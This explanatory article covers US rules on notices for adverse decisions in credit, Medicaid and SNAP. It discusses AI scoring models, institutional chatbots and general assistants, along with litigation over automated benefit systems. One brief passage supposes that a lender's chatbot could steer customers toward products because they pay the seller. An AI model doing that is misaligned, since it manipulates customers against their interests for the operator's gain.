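# How AI systems should communicate adverse decisions in credit, benefits and insurance

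## What an adverse decision is and where AI takes part

An adverse decision is one in which a lender, public agency or insurer refuses, ends or reduces a person's credit, benefit or insurance, or makes it materially more expensive. The institution usually must then send a notice, a formal message that gives the outcome, the reasons and the ways to contest the decision. AI now takes part at several points. A statistical model may score the applicant, a chatbot may deliver or discuss the result, and the person may paste the letter into a general assistant such as ChatGPT and ask what to do.

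US credit and consumer-reporting laws use the term "adverse action" for decisions that trigger a notice. The term's scope varies by statute, and it excludes some decisions that leave a person worse off.

### What counts as adverse

In September 1980 Terry Fischl, a 27-year-old homeowner with two sales jobs, applied through a New Orleans car dealership to borrow $12,000 toward a $15,000 BMW. The dealership passed the application to General Motors Acceptance Corporation (GMAC), a car lender, whose staff obtained a credit report and turned him down. Six days after applying, he had a form letter that gave one reason, "credit references are insufficient." GMAC had actually rejected him because his credit history was short and showed no sustained monthly payments as large as the car would require. The credit report also mistakenly listed one of his current jobs as a past one and recorded a Sears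 account in good standing as a mere inquiry. Fischl could not have learned any of this from the letter, on which GMAC had marked the section about outside sources of information "inapplicable". These facts come from *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), the ruling by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in the lawsuit he later brought.

In a hypothetical benefits case, a public program pays for 40 hours of home care a week for a man who cannot dress or cook by himself. At his yearly reassessment, a nurse enters new answers into the agency's scoring tool, the tool places him in a lower category of need, and the agency cuts his care to 28 hours. The agency has not refused him the benefit, but he now spends some evenings without help.

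In a real insurance case, Rich Kaplan of Seattle, who has a rare and severe autoimmune clotting disease, was denied coverage for a therapy that a clinician had recommended. According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), he used ChatGPT to find studies, trials and case reports and turn them into a literature review with citations. The review supported an appeal, and he won approval through arbitration. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and picked the story, so it doesn't show how often such appeals succeed.

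Other adverse decisions are easier to miss. A bank approves a credit card with a much lower limit than the customer asked for, or an insurer renews a policy at a higher premium. A lender agrees to a car loan, but over fewer years or with a larger down payment. Lenders call this last kind a counteroffer. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* warns bank compliance officers against treating it as an approval. If the applicant accepts the counteroffer, the refusal of the original request no longer legally counts as adverse action, although the borrower still got less than they wanted.

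A lender can deny an application before the applicant fills out a form. For example, a loan officer who tells a caller that a past bankruptcy rules out a mortgage has denied an application. If an application is missing a document, the lender may deny it for that reason, or may ask for the document and set a deadline. If the applicant misses the deadline, the lender can drop the application without writing again. A lender that already has enough information to decide cannot give missing paperwork as its reason for a denial.

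### Why institutions have to give reasons

US credit law gives the clearest statement of what reasons are for. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress amended it to add race, color, religion, national origin, age and receipt of public assistance, and to require lenders to explain their refusals. The duty to explain came only from the Senate's bill. The committee that reconciled it with the House's bill kept the Senate's text, but required the reasons to be "specific" and let the smallest lenders give them orally. The White House's file on the bill, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976), held at the Ford presidential library, documents this history. President Ford's signing statement is mostly about discrimination, including the kind that might arise from foreign boycotts, and has one sentence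 on the right to reasons.

The Senate committee gave three purposes for that right in a passage that the Fifth Circuit quoted in Fischl's case.

One purpose was to expose and deter discrimination. The senators reasoned that lenders who know they will have to explain a refusal will be more reluctant to refuse people for reasons they cannot admit to. A government lawyer who reviewed the bill for the White House similarly argued that a lender that must explain its standards has an incentive to use only relevant ones. This deterrent acts before any letter is sent, but it depends on the letter being true, because a lender could otherwise cite something innocuous when the real ground was a protected characteristic, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. The explanation therefore needs to be faithful, meaning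 that it names the factors that actually produced the decision, whether or not it sounds plausible. Even a faithful letter to one applicant reveals little about how the lender treated everyone else, so Shanklin and colleagues see direct unequal treatment as the main target.

Another purpose was to let applicants correct mistakes when a lender had relied on "misinformation or inadequate information". An earlier statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, already gave people a right to learn what a credit bureau held on them, and the lawyer's memo argued that this right would be more useful to someone who knew why the lender had refused. The memo also addressed the main objection in Congress, which was cost. Nearly all the lenders concerned already had to notify people when a credit report had contributed to a refusal, so including the reasons would add a negligible cost.

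The last purpose was to educate rejected applicants about "where and how their credit status is deficient". The committee's examples were a short time living in the area, a recent change of job, and debts that were already too large. Decades later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, listed the same three purposes in *Innovation spotlight*, a now archived blog post on machine-learning models.

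The judges found that Fischl could not use GMAC's letter to improve his application, correct his record or guard against discrimination. A letter can also serve one of these purposes but not another. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance at the time, a lender could give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. Such a reason may faithfully reflect the decision, and it helps the applicant look for an error, but it gives little guidance on what to change. The senators had only predicted the educational benefit, and there is reason to doubt it. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) cites analysts who find the notices rarely actionable and of limited practical value.

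Congress was also thinking only of credit, and its purposes don't all apply equally well to benefits and insurance. The man who lost 12 hours of home care has no application to improve, but he needs to know which of the nurse's answers moved him into the lower category, in case it was wrong. Kaplan's appeal succeeded because it added medical evidence, so the problem was close to what the senators called "inadequate information". In benefits and health insurance, correcting a decision probably matters more than educating the person, and a useful notice has to identify the specific record or rule the person might dispute.

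### The course of a denial

Fischl's case went through every stage of a denial. A credit supervisor made the decision. Someone at GMAC then had to decide which considerations had counted most and word them as reasons, which GMAC sent in a form letter. Fischl contested the outcome, first by telephoning the supervisor and the supervisor's boss, who gave him more specific reasons, and later in court. After the denial, he borrowed $12,000 from a local bank at a lower interest rate than GMAC's.

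Each stage can go wrong independently. The appeals court objected to GMAC's letter, not to its refusal to lend, and held that the clearer explanation by telephone did not make up for the letter. Where software does the work, an accurate model's decision can likewise be explained with a false reason, or with a correct one worded so that nobody understands it.

### Three roles for AI

The *decision model* is the statistical or AI system that scores, ranks or classifies the person. In lending, it typically estimates the probability that the applicant will default, and the lender refuses the application when the estimate passes a set threshold. The model outputs a number without reasons. The institution holds everything needed to work out the reasons, including the applicant's data, the model and the threshold, but staff still have to choose a method for extracting them. This choice is hard because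 tests of whether an explanation is faithful can disagree. Shanklin and colleagues showed that any two of three published tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The institution can therefore get the reasons wrong, even though it is best placed to know them. The institution uses the model for its own purposes, such as avoiding losses or rationing care, and when an employee overrides the score, even a perfect account of the model leaves out part of the decision.

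The *institution's assistant* is a chatbot or voice agent run by or for the organization that made the decision. At a CFPB event in October 2020, some participants proposed chatbots as a way to make denial notices more engaging, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook. What the assistant can report depends on what the institution has connected it to. If it has access to the decision record, it can give the recorded reasons and check whether a document has arrived. An assistant with access only to general help pages can give only common reasons for denials, and the customer may be unable to tell from the chat window which kind is answering. The assistant works for the institution, whose interests partly match the customer's, since a wrong explanation can lead to a lawsuit like Fischl's. Their interests diverge when the conversation turns to what the customer might buy next, because the assistant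 might steer the customer, which means directing them toward a product because it pays the seller.

An *independent assistant* is a general AI assistant that the person consults about someone else's decision. It works from the letter, anything else the person supplies and general knowledge, and has no access to the model or the file. Its task is to help the person, though the company that provides it has its own commercial interests.

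Fischl's letter shows how much this limits an assistant. If he had given the letter to a present-day assistant and said he was paying $564.80 a month on his mortgage, it might well have suggested the mortgage as proof that he could manage a car loan. But GMAC's method of judging applicants ignored payments on debts secured by real estate, and nothing in the letter indicated that. The assistant could still have told him that the stated reason was too vague to act on, and that he should ask GMAC for the specific grounds and get his credit report, which contained both errors. More documents help too. OpenAI notes that answers about health care become more reliable when they draw on material such as the user's own insurance plan. Even then, an independent assistant that states why a lender refused someone is guessing unless it has the lender's own reasons.

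### How common each role is

More financial companies use AI to talk to customers than to assess them. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (April 2026), a worldwide survey, found that 74% of firms were piloting or using AI for customer support and 54% for credit risk and underwriting. Customer support was more common among fintechs (technology-based financial firms), at 82%, than among traditional institutions, at 67%, though a support chatbot may never discuss a denial. Insurance underwriting and claims handling were among the rarer uses, which may only mean that few respondents sell insurance. The survey leaves out the agencies that pay public benefits, so it doesn't show how often AI decides or explains a benefit cut.

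Customers report the same imbalance. Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) asked 4,073 US adults in September and October 2025 about banks, lenders, insurers and similar companies. About 46% said they had met AI in a customer service chatbot, and 16% in an automated credit decision. The second number is almost certainly too low, because customers can't see a scoring model the way they can see a chatbot. Consumer Reports expects that AI has played a larger part in people's financial dealings than they realize.

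People widely use independent assistants for money and insurance questions. In the consulting firm PwC's *Consumer Lending Radar Survey 2026* (2026), 45% of consumers had asked a generative AI tool a financial question in the past year, and 67% expected AI to inform their next borrowing decision. OpenAI counts between 1.6 and 1.9 million ChatGPT messages a week about health insurance, including questions about comparing plans, understanding prices and handling claims. It is unknown how many of those messages come from people who have received a denial letter.

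## What US credit law requires a lender to say

Two federal laws govern the letter that a US lender sends after turning someone down. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires the lender to give its reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires it to identify any credit report it used, so the applicant can check the report for errors. The two requirements are easy to confuse because the government's sample letters combine them.

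ECOA leaves most of the detail to Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve wrote in the 1970s and the CFPB took over in 2011. The CFPB publishes an official commentary that interprets the regulation. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* contains the rules on notices, which make no exception for lenders that use machine learning to make decisions.

### When a lender owes a notice

Under the CFPB's definition, a lender takes adverse action when it refuses credit in roughly the amount or on roughly the terms requested, or refuses an application for a higher limit. Closing an account or worsening its terms also counts, unless the lender does the same to all or nearly all accounts of that class. Under these rules, a bank therefore owes notice if it closes only the accounts with limits under $400, but not if it raises the rate on every card of one type.

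The definition has exclusions, which apply even to actions that otherwise fit it. A lender doesn't have to give notice when it closes the account of someone who is currently behind on it, blocks a card purchase that looks fraudulent, or turns down a request for a type of loan it doesn't offer. It generally does have to give notice if it closes an account because of a past missed payment.

A lender can also deny a person who never filled out an application, as in the earlier example of the caller with a past bankruptcy. An inquiry becomes an application based on how the lender responds, whatever the person asked. Suppose a man calls about a loan to buy vacant land, gives his income and the price, and asks if he qualifies. If the employee describes the bank's general policies and offers to send a form, the call was only an inquiry. If the employee weighs his income and tells him no, the bank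 has denied an application and must give him a notice.

This test doesn't depend on a human giving the answer, although the commentary doesn't mention chatbots. If a lender's AI assistant asks for a customer's income and then tells them they wouldn't qualify, it has probably triggered the duty. The lender would need a way to detect such conversations to know when it must send a letter.

### Deadlines and contents

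A lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant whether it has approved the application, refused it or made a counteroffer. An application is complete once the lender has all the information it normally considers, including any credit report it orders itself, and the lender must be reasonably diligent in collecting that information. The lender also has 30 days to send a notice after it closes an existing account or reduces the credit available on it. A notice mailed within the 30 days meets the deadline, even if it arrives a few days later.

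If a lender sends a counteroffer without reasons and the applicant accepts it, the lender never has to explain why it refused the original request. If the applicant hasn't accepted within 90 days, the lender must send a notice of adverse action, so the reasons can arrive much later. The lender doesn't have to keep the offer open for the full 90 days. It can avoid the second letter by including its reasons for refusing the original request with the counteroffer. That is also better for the applicant, who can then weigh the smaller loan knowing what was wrong with the larger request.

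When documents are missing and the lender chooses to ask for them, it must send a written request that lists what it needs, sets a reasonable deadline and warns that it will drop the application if the documents don't arrive in time. It may ask by phone first, but if the applicant doesn't supply the information, it must still write within the original 30 days. An applicant who sends the documents late may have to reapply.

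The notice must be in writing and give the action taken, the lender's name and address, a standard paragraph on ECOA's ban on discrimination, and the federal agency that oversees the lender's compliance. It doesn't have to use the words "adverse action". The lender must also either state its reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. If the applicant asks, the lender has 30 days to answer. Even an applicant who asks immediately may therefore wait about two months after completing the application to learn the reasons, and a lender that chooses this option doesn't have to give reasons to an applicant who never asks.

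Some applicants get less than this. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give all the required information orally. A business with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing. When two people apply together, the lender has to notify only one of them. When someone applies to several lenders through a broker or website and accepts one of the offers, the lenders that refused don't have to notify the applicant. If the applicant accepts no offer, every lender that refused must give notice. One letter can cover all of these lenders, but if it includes reasons, it must show which lender gave each one.

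### What makes a reason specific

Regulation B requires the lender's reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender can't attribute a denial to its "internal standards or policies" or tell the applicant only that they missed the qualifying score. Either statement would be true of almost any denial, so it doesn't help the applicant check for errors or see what to improve.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This comes close to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful. If a decision model produced the denial, the lender may list only factors the model scored, and it may not omit one that was a principal reason. It must disclose a principal reason such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see how a car's age relates to repaying a loan.

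When a lender combines a model with human judgment, the commentary requires the reasons to come from the stage the applicant failed. If the model passes an applicant but a loan officer rejects them after reading the file, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the model scored some of the same factors. If the model places the applicant in a gray band between approval and denial and the officer then rejects them, the reasons must come from both stages. If a lender automatically rejects an applicant because of a past bankruptcy, it must give the bankruptcy as the reason.

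To give the correct reasons under these rules, a lender that uses AI has to record which stage stopped each application. Software that explains the model's score will give the wrong reasons whenever a loan officer or an automatic rule made the decision.

The commentary sets no number of reasons but advises that more than four are "not likely to be helpful". That advice suits a simple scorecard, where four factors may account for most of a low score. But a model with hundreds of inputs may reject someone because of many small shortfalls, so four accurate reasons could explain only a small part of the result. The regulation sets no minimum share of the result that the reasons must cover. The commentary also accepts more than one statistical method for choosing the reasons.

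The reason a lender gives must be true, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Most readers can guess what was wrong with the "length of residence" in the earlier example, but other factors are harder to interpret. A letter that lists "number of credit accounts" can meet the legal requirement and still leave the applicant unsure whether to open an account or close one.

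### The credit-report notice

The FCRA applies when a lender bases adverse action at least partly on a consumer report, which usually means a file from a credit bureau. The U.S. Code's *§ 1681m. Requirements on users of consumer reports* then entitles the applicant to:

- the name, address and phone number of the agency that supplied the report, with a statement that the agency didn't make the decision and can't explain it
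- the credit score, if the lender used one, and the key factors that lowered it
- notice of the right to a free copy of the report from that agency within 60 days
- notice of the right to dispute inaccurate or incomplete information with the agency.

This is the notice that would have helped Terry Fischl find the two errors in his credit report.

The key factors resemble the principal reasons under ECOA, but they explain the score rather than the lender's decision. Suppose a woman applies for a car loan and the lender considers her credit score and income. High credit card balances have lowered her score, but it is still good enough. The lender refuses because her income is too low for the monthly payment. A correct letter gives income as the principal reason and lists card balances as a key factor in her score. If she reads the two as one list, she may spend a year paying off her cards and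 still have too little income for the loan.

If the lender had sent her only the key factors, it could have met its FCRA duty and still violated ECOA. The commentary states that key factors are no substitute for principal reasons. Telling an applicant that the lender consulted a credit report is not enough either. If the lender refused credit because the report showed unpaid debts, it must say so.

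| | ECOA and Regulation B | FCRA |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the notice | Lenders | Anyone who uses a consumer report against a consumer, including insurers, landlords and employers |
| What triggers it | Adverse action on credit, whatever information the lender used | Adverse action based at least partly on a consumer report |
| What it explains | The lender's decision | The credit score, if the lender used one |
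| How many items | The principal reasons, ideally no more than four | Up to four key factors, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries |
| What the 60 days are for | Asking the lender for reasons that it left out | Getting a free report from the agency |
| Business applicants | Covered, with looser rules for larger firms | Not covered |

A borrower who accepts a costlier loan has no right to reasons under ECOA, but the FCRA may still entitle them to a notice. If the lender used a credit report to set terms materially worse than those a substantial share of its customers get, another part of § 1681m generally requires it to tell the borrower so. This notice refers to the credit report but does not explain the lender's reasoning.

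### The CFPB's circulars on AI models

By 2022 some lenders were using models so complex that they had trouble working out why an application had failed. The CFPB stated in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (Circular 2022-03, 2022) that these lenders must still give specific reasons, and that a lender may not use a model that leaves it unable to give accurate ones. A lender can't use its failure to understand its own model as a defense.

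As a workaround, lenders can run separate software after a decision to estimate which inputs drove it. In a footnote to the circular, the CFPB pointed out that these methods only approximate the model, and that a lender must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for the least interpretable models. This was the circular's most demanding point, because a lender can easily produce a plausible list of reasons but may struggle to show that the list is right.

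*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders against choosing the nearest item from the checklist of common reasons in the government's sample letters when none of them fits. If a model rejects an applicant because of their profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably be unlawful, even if the lender believes that the profession predicts income. If a bank cuts a customer's card limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the bank would likely have to give details such as the type of store or goods. The CFPB cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that a card company, CompuCredit, had reduced the limits of people who used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

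The CFPB also connected this demand for precision to the rule that lenders don't have to explain how a factor counted. The name of the factor has to be exact because it may be all the applicant is told.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed on its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. One was a 2022 opinion that ECOA protects existing customers as well as new applicants.

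Lenders still have the same duties after the withdrawal because the circulars were never binding. The 2023 circular included a statement that such documents do not "impose any legal requirements on external parties". The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute, and the ban on citing internal standards comes from Regulation B. The requirement to describe the factors actually scored comes from the commentary, which already included the warning about ticking the closest item before the CFPB repeated it in a circular. Existing customers are still covered because the regulation's definition of adverse action includes closing an account.

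Lenders no longer have the CFPB's view of how those rules apply to particular cases. A lender could now argue that "insufficient projected income" fairly describes a model that scores professions. The argument is weak, because the model scored the profession and not the income, but the document in which the CFPB rejected it is no longer in effect. Neither is the footnote on validation. A court could still reach the same conclusion from the word "accurately", but it would have to do so without the CFPB's guidance.

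### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

On April 22, 2026 the CFPB published a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), that removes the "effects test". Under that test, a neutral lending policy could be unlawful discrimination if it disproportionately harmed a protected group and lacked a sufficient business justification. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts special lending programs for disadvantaged groups. It took effect on July 21, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress.

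The rule does not amend the notice provisions in § 1002.9 or the commentary on them, and the CFPB stated that it creates no new or revised disclosure requirements. One of the revised comments repeats that a lender must send the usual notice when it rejects someone for a special lending program.

But the rule reduces what a person can do with a truthful reason. Suppose a lender's letters show that it often refuses people over length of residence, and that this mostly affects applicants of one national origin. Under the old regulation, someone could have challenged the factor because of its effect. As the CFPB now reads ECOA, a neutral factor is unlawful only if the lender designed or applied it as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, intending to favor or disfavor people on that basis. A letter that names the factor very rarely reveals the lender's intention.

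On May 1, 2026, the CFPB also changed its separate rules on collecting data about small-business lending. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, lenders covered by those rules no longer have to report their reasons for denials. Small businesses still have a right to know why they were denied, but outsiders lose a way to compare denial reasons across lenders.

Two lawsuits challenge the April rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations filed one in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026. They didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, so lenders have had to follow it since July, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). Both sides must finish filing arguments by January 12, 2027, and the loser will probably appeal, according to the blog. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups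 filed the other suit in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them, described the suit in a press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

Both suits concern discrimination, discouragement and special lending programs. If the plaintiffs win, neutral factors may again be open to challenge because of their effects, but lenders will still have to give the same notices.

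### Enforcement

The CFPB shares enforcement with other federal agencies and the states, and applicants can also sue, as Fischl did. State enforcement matters more when the federal regulator is withdrawing guidance. In July 2025, two months after the CFPB withdrew the circulars, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company that used AI models in its lending decisions.

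The attorney general's office alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for unfair effects on Black and Hispanic applicants, automatically rejected some people because of their immigration status, and sent inaccurate denial notices. Under the settlement, Earnest must test its models for discrimination and set up internal controls on how it uses them. No court ruled on the allegations, so the case sets no precedent for how accurate an AI lender's reasons must be. It does show that a state was willing to pursue a lender over allegedly inaccurate reasons without the circulars. The revised Regulation B would make the claim about unfair effects harder to bring, though state law may still support it. The revision would not affect the claim about the notices.

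PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), a trade report from November 18, covers a warning from Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr about the data lenders use in credit decisions. Records of rent and employment can act as proxies, or stand-ins, for a protected characteristic such as race, even when the lender never collects that information. A governor's warning doesn't bind lenders, but the Federal Reserve supervises many banks.

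According to PYMNTS, the rights of a borrower who is turned down over rental history depend on how the lender got the record. A record bought from a company that compiles tenant histories is normally a consumer report, so the applicant gets the company's name, a free copy of the report and the right to dispute it. If the lender called the landlord, there is no agency to name. The FCRA instead gives the applicant 60 days to ask in writing what kind of information the lender relied on, and the lender must mention this right when it tells the applicant about the denial. If the applicant supplied the rent receipts, the FCRA requires no notice about them. Regulation B applies in all three cases, so the lender must name rental history if it was a principal reason for the denial.

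## What benefits law requires an agency to say

A person who loses Medicaid or food assistance can usually demand both reasons and a hearing, and can often keep the benefit until an official has heard the case. A rejected borrower can demand reasons from a lender but not a hearing. The difference comes from the Constitution, which forbids states from taking someone's property without due process of law. That rule doesn't bind private lenders, and an applicant has no property right in a loan that hasn't been granted.

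### Why a benefit counts as property

In the 1960s New York City could stop a family's welfare payments and hold the full hearing afterwards. When recipients sued, officials answered that welfare was a privilege, so withdrawing it took nothing the recipients owned. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). Under the ruling, people who meet the statute's conditions have a legal claim to the payments, which makes the payments property, and the agency must offer a hearing before it stops them. The state's interest in saving money did not outweigh the harm to a family left with nothing to live on while it waited for a hearing.

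The hearing can be informal, but the recipient must be able to speak to the person deciding, present evidence and question adverse witnesses. The recipient may bring a lawyer, though the state doesn't have to supply one. Before the hearing, the agency must send a notice "detailing the reasons" for the termination, so that the recipient knows what evidence to bring.

Six years later the justices allowed the government to stop Social Security disability payments without a prior hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) set out three factors that courts still weigh when they decide how much process a person is owed:

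- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong result, and how much an additional safeguard would help
- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of the safeguard.

Disability payments don't depend on poverty, and decisions about them rest largely on doctors' written reports, which a hearing is less likely to correct. A person who won later would also get full back pay. Medicaid and food assistance are closer to the welfare payments in *Goldberg*, because the people who receive them have few other resources.

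Automation affects the second factor most. A caseworker's mistake usually harms one family, while a mistake in a formula recurs in every case with the same facts. An appeal can correct only the case of the person who brings it, and people who receive vague letters may never appeal.

### What Medicaid and SNAP notices must contain

Medicaid is the joint federal and state health program for people with low incomes. Its notice rules are in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. In the earlier example, where a man's home care fell from 40 hours a week to 28, § 431.210 requires the agency to tell him what it intends to do and when, the specific reasons, and the regulation that supports the cut or the change in law that requires it. The agency must also explain how to get a hearing and under what circumstances his care would continue in the meantime.

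Section 431.211 requires the agency to send this letter at least 10 days before the cut. The agency can wait until the day of the cut in a few situations, such as when it has confirmed the person's death, the person has asked in writing to leave the program, or mail has come back with no forwarding address. If it has facts that point to probable fraud, it can shorten the notice to five days, but must first verify those facts through another source if possible.

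The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people buy food, has a similar rule at 7 CFR 273.13. The eCFR's *Notice of adverse action* requires the letter to explain the proposed action and the reason in "easily understandable language". The letter must also give a phone number, mention any free legal help, and warn the household that it may have to repay benefits it receives during an unsuccessful appeal. The state usually has to mail the letter at least 10 days before the action takes effect. If the household reported the change in a signed statement and the state needs nothing else to work out the new amount, the letter can arrive as late as the reduced payment does.

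The federal SNAP rule doesn't require the state to cite the regulation it relied on. Some states add this requirement. Montana DPHHS's *Notice of Adverse Action*, a manual for eligibility staff, requires notices to cite both the state and federal regulations. A citation means little to most recipients, but it lets a legal aid lawyer check whether the rule supports the decision.

| | Medicaid | SNAP | Credit |
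|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for the notice | 10 days before the change | 10 days before the change | 30 days after a completed application or a cut to an existing account |
| Reasons | Specific reasons | The reason, in easily understandable language | Principal reasons, or the right to ask for them |
| Legal rule relied on | Required | Not required federally | Not required |
| Hearing | Yes | Yes | No |
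| While the person contests it | Coverage often continues | Benefits often continue, but the household may have to repay them | The denial stands |

Neither benefits rule requires the agency to disclose that software made the decision, or specifies whether "reasons" include the answers used in a calculation, the formula, or the result the person would have needed. Courts have had to decide case by case what "reasons" include.

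### Keeping the benefit during an appeal

The 10 days give the recipient time to stop the cut. In Oklahoma, for example, a household that asks for a hearing within the notice period keeps its SNAP benefits at the old level unless it waives them, according to Oklahoma DHS, the state's human services department. The state normally has 60 days from the request to issue a decision, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2025) lets the household postpone the hearing by up to 30 more days.

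Medicaid coverage also continues after a timely hearing request, unless it turns out at the hearing that the only issue is one of law or policy. This exception could matter a lot when an agency uses a formula. If the man with the home care says the nurse recorded that he can dress himself when he can't, he is disputing a fact, so his 40 hours should continue. If he accepts every answer the nurse recorded but argues that the formula gives people like him too few hours, the agency may reply that he is disputing its policy. He can't choose between these arguments unless the letter shows him the nurse's answers.

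### Four automated systems in court

In Idaho, Arkansas, Michigan and Tennessee, software produced the decisions mostly by applying formulas and fixed rules. The agencies could therefore have explained their results more easily than a lender can explain a machine-learning model, but their letters left out information people needed.

Idaho's Medicaid program gave adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for services, which it calculated by applying a formula to an assessment of their needs. In 2011 many budgets dropped, and the state's letters gave the new amount without explaining why it was lower. The state at first treated the formula as a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal judge blocked the reductions until the state sent adequate notices, and an appeals court upheld that order in 2015. By then the plaintiffs had obtained the formula and had experts examine it.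 The state had discarded many past records and built the formula on a small, flawed set of those that remained. In 2016 the judge held that the formula violated due process because it produced arbitrary budgets. A clear letter would not have fixed the formula, but the state's secrecy had kept people from finding the problem.

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgment to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. The state then replaced that judgment with an algorithm that sorted people into tiers, each with a set number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. The state's letters listed people's new hours but not which answers had put them in a lower tier, and in a federal case, *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, a judge found such letters inadequate. The better-known state case, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*,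 concerned the notice that the department owed the public before it changed the rule. The department had not made clear that an algorithm would replace the nurses' discretion. The state supreme court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm in 2017, and the trial judge struck down the rule the next year. The litigation also exposed errors in how the software handled diabetes and cerebral palsy, which no recipient could have spotted from a letter that gave only a total.

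In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared claimants' records with employers' and flagged discrepancies as possible fraud. The system sent questionnaires, often to online accounts that people had stopped checking after they found work. If nobody answered within about 10 days, it could find fraud without any employee reviewing the case. The agency then sent a letter accusing the claimant of intentionally misleading it, but didn't identify the false statement. It demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and seized wages and tax refunds. The agency later reviewed about 22,000 findings that the system had made alone and reversed 93% of them.

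Grant Bauserman, who lost a tax refund this way, sued with other claimants. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could seek money from the state for a violation of their due process rights under the Michigan constitution. The court was ruling on whether the suit could proceed, so it took their account as true and did not decide whether the letters were adequate. The state settled for $20 million, a costlier outcome for an agency than an order to rewrite a letter.

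TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid program, moved its eligibility decisions to a new system in 2019. In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), a federal judge found that the system sometimes failed to load the right data, put people in the wrong households and overlooked categories in which they still qualified. The state sent enrollees letters saying that their coverage was ending, but didn't tell them, among other things, that they could still ask for a hearing if they had a good reason for missing the appeal deadline. The judge held that the state had violated the Medicaid statute, due process and disability law. A letter from such a system could report the calculation accurately and still be wrong because the system had counted the wrong people, so enrollees need to see whom the agency counted to catch the mistake.

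### Florida's termination letters

A Florida lawsuit has produced the most detailed account of how a computer system can lose the reasons for a decision. After the pandemic, states resumed checking whether people still qualified for Medicaid, and Florida ended coverage for some 500,000 people whose income it judged too high. Chianne D., a mother whose family lost coverage, and other enrollees sued in August 2023, arguing that the state's letters ending their coverage made it impossible to tell whether the decision was right.

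The state's FLORIDA computer system both decides who qualifies and generates the letters. The State of Florida's *Motion to Stay Injunction Pending Appeal* (2026) says it has done so for 35 years. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law* (2026) describes how the system decides. For each person in a home, it first works out which relatives to count, so a mother and two children can have three separate calculations. It then compares each person's income with the limits for the categories that might cover them, such as parents or children aged 1 to 19. A caseworker can see the income, the deductions and the limit on one screen.

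If the person fails the Medicaid test, the system tests them for Medically Needy, a program that covers people over the limit once their medical bills reach a set amount each month. It then deletes the failed Medicaid calculation, including the comparison that ended the person's coverage, but keeps the underlying data. The new screen also shows a "countable net income" that differs from the deleted figure because it leaves out certain deductions. An employee who looks up the case later may find a figure that was not used to end the person's coverage.

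Overnight, another program gathers every action the state took that day for the person who receives the family's mail and merges them into one letter. The state thought one letter would confuse people less than several. But a parent could get a letter with several sections titled "Medicaid", in which one child was eligible and another was not, and nothing showed that the sections dealt with different categories. A senior official admitted that readers couldn't tell from the first page what was happening. The letters also referred to "your application" when the family had not applied for anything.

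Florida argued that a notice doesn't need to give individual facts or explain the law, because the public is presumed to know the law and can ask the call center or a local office for more. *Chianne D. Fact Sheet* (2026), by Florida Health Justice Project, one of the groups that brought the case, summarizes this defense. Judge Marcia Morales Howard rejected it in January 2026, writing that the letters "border on the incomprehensible". *Case Explainer* (Avery, DeBriere and colleagues, 2026) reports that she also found that the call center did not make up for them. The judges in Fischl's case had likewise said that GMAC's phone call did not make up for its notice.

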